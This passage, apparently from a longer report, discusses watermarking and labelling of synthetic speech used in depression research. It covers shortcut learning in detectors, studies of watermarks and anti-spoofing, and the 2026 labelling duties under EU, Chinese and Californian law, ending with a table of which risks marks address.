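A depression detector trained on DepressGEN's synthetic patients may have learned to recognise the program that generated their speech instead of signs of depression, though researchers have not tested whether depression detectors learn this shortcut. If only those patients' recordings carried a watermark, the detector could learn that cue even more easily, and it might then flag a healthy caller whose speech had passed through translation software that adds a watermark.

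DepFlow adds 194 synthetic utterances to the roughly 86 real ones from each severely depressed speaker, but only 13 for each speaker in the healthiest group. If it watermarked its output, about 69% of the utterances from severely depressed speakers would have the watermark, compared with 13% from the healthiest. The watermark would then be a far stronger cue for severe depression than gloomy words are.

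Müller and Debus solved the problem for deepfake detectors by training on two copies of every genuine and synthetic recording, one with the watermark and one without. The watermark then gave no information about whether a recording was synthetic, and watermarking genuine speech changed the false-positive rate by less than one percentage point. Researchers could do the same with depressed and non-depressed speech.

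Training detectors of synthetic speech on watermarked recordings may help only with the watermarks used in training. In *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a mixture of watermarks to genuine and synthetic speech. Detectors trained on this mixture performed better on the same watermarks in one test, but made more errors than a detector without this training when most recordings had unfamiliar watermarks. Newer watermarks interfered less with detection. With watermarks on three quarters of the recordings, WavMark raised one detector's equal error rate from 7.32% to 9.90%, while AudioSeal raised it only to 7.46%.

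For a private research dataset, the safest method is probably a list of which files are synthetic, which generator made them and at what setting. Researchers can then exclude or balance the synthetic files without altering the sound. They could add a watermark to the copies they publish, in case the list gets lost.

### Labelling duties in late 2026

In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, changed the timetable. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, while those already on the market had until 2 December 2026.

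According to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, EU law does not require providers to mark content that entered circulation before 2 August 2026, although the European Commission recommends marking it where possible. A cloned voicemail from the spring of 2026 may therefore have no mark, even if its maker now obeys the law.

Article 50 requires marks to be robust as far as is technically feasible, but how robust that is remains open to dispute, since a neural codec can erase a well-known watermark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give practical advice on the article. The Commission approved their content in a communication of 20 July but deferred formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the accompanying voluntary code of practice generally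 calls for several layers of marking, and that breaches of the marking duty can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Several layers make sense for speech because a signed record is precise but easily lost, and a watermark can survive a phone call, although it is less certain.

Article 50(4) separately requires *deployers*, the organisations and professionals who use such systems, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake partly by its resemblance to existing persons, objects, places or events, so the duty clearly covers a clone of a real mother's voice but less clearly an invented patient with a new voice. The duty does not cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so it may well not apply to a father in a custody dispute.

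Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to open-weight generators, but the Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. That exclusion could cover DepFlow as long as it is used only for research. A company that built the same model into a training course for European students would have to mark the voices as synthetic.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. They require services that generate or imitate voices to add a noticeable label, which can be a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm in the audio, or a visible notice in the app that plays it. The accompanying national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives their name or code and a reference number for the content.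 The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

China's rules let a provider supply a file without the noticeable label if the customer asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep a log of the customer's details for at least six months, so the log might no longer exist if a custody case begins a year later. The rules also require online platforms to check for hidden labels and forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously. They apply to online services, so a research group that generates depressive speech for its own experiments would mostly fall outside them.

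A 2025 amendment moved the start of California's AI Transparency Act to 2 August 2026. The act requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to include hidden disclosures in audio and offer a free detection tool. A small clinic's voice generator would be far below the threshold.

### Which risks the marks address

| Risk | What marks and records can do | What they leave untouched |
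|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Expose some fakes, trace some accounts and keep synthetic speech out of datasets | Unmarked generators, edited real speech and false statements about a genuine speaker |
| Stereotypes | Show how many "depressed" voices come from the same generator | How narrow the range of those voices is |
| Psychological harm | Tell a listener that nobody is in danger, if the message arrives in time | Distress at the sound itself or at being imitated |

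Watermarks work best against fabrication when the deceiver is careless or works on a large scale. Someone who invents 500 participants for an online study may not bother to look for a generator that doesn't watermark its output, and the researchers could check every upload for common watermarks. If they find one, they should contact the participant rather than assume fraud, because some people speak through synthetic voices for medical reasons. Someone who needs only one convincing message has more time and more reason to avoid a service that watermarks its output.

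Correctly labeling a synthetic voice does not make it more representative of people with depression. Suppose a psychology department buys 50 simulated patients, each with a valid signed record, and all of them speak slowly and quietly. The students know that every voice is synthetic, but they may still learn to overlook a depressed patient who jokes with his doctor. If the records include the generator and its settings, their teacher can at least see that all 50 came from one model at one severity setting, and add patients made with other models or settings.

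A label can prevent distress only if listeners receive it before they become frightened. A signed record in a file doesn't help a woman who hears her brother's cloned voice on the phone, and even a perfect watermark would help only if her phone checked for it during the call. A spoken notice works on any device, but a deceiver will leave it out, so it is better suited to honest uses, such as a public exhibit about depression, where visitors can decide whether to listen. No label would prevent distress for the bereaved student who has to interview Katrina.
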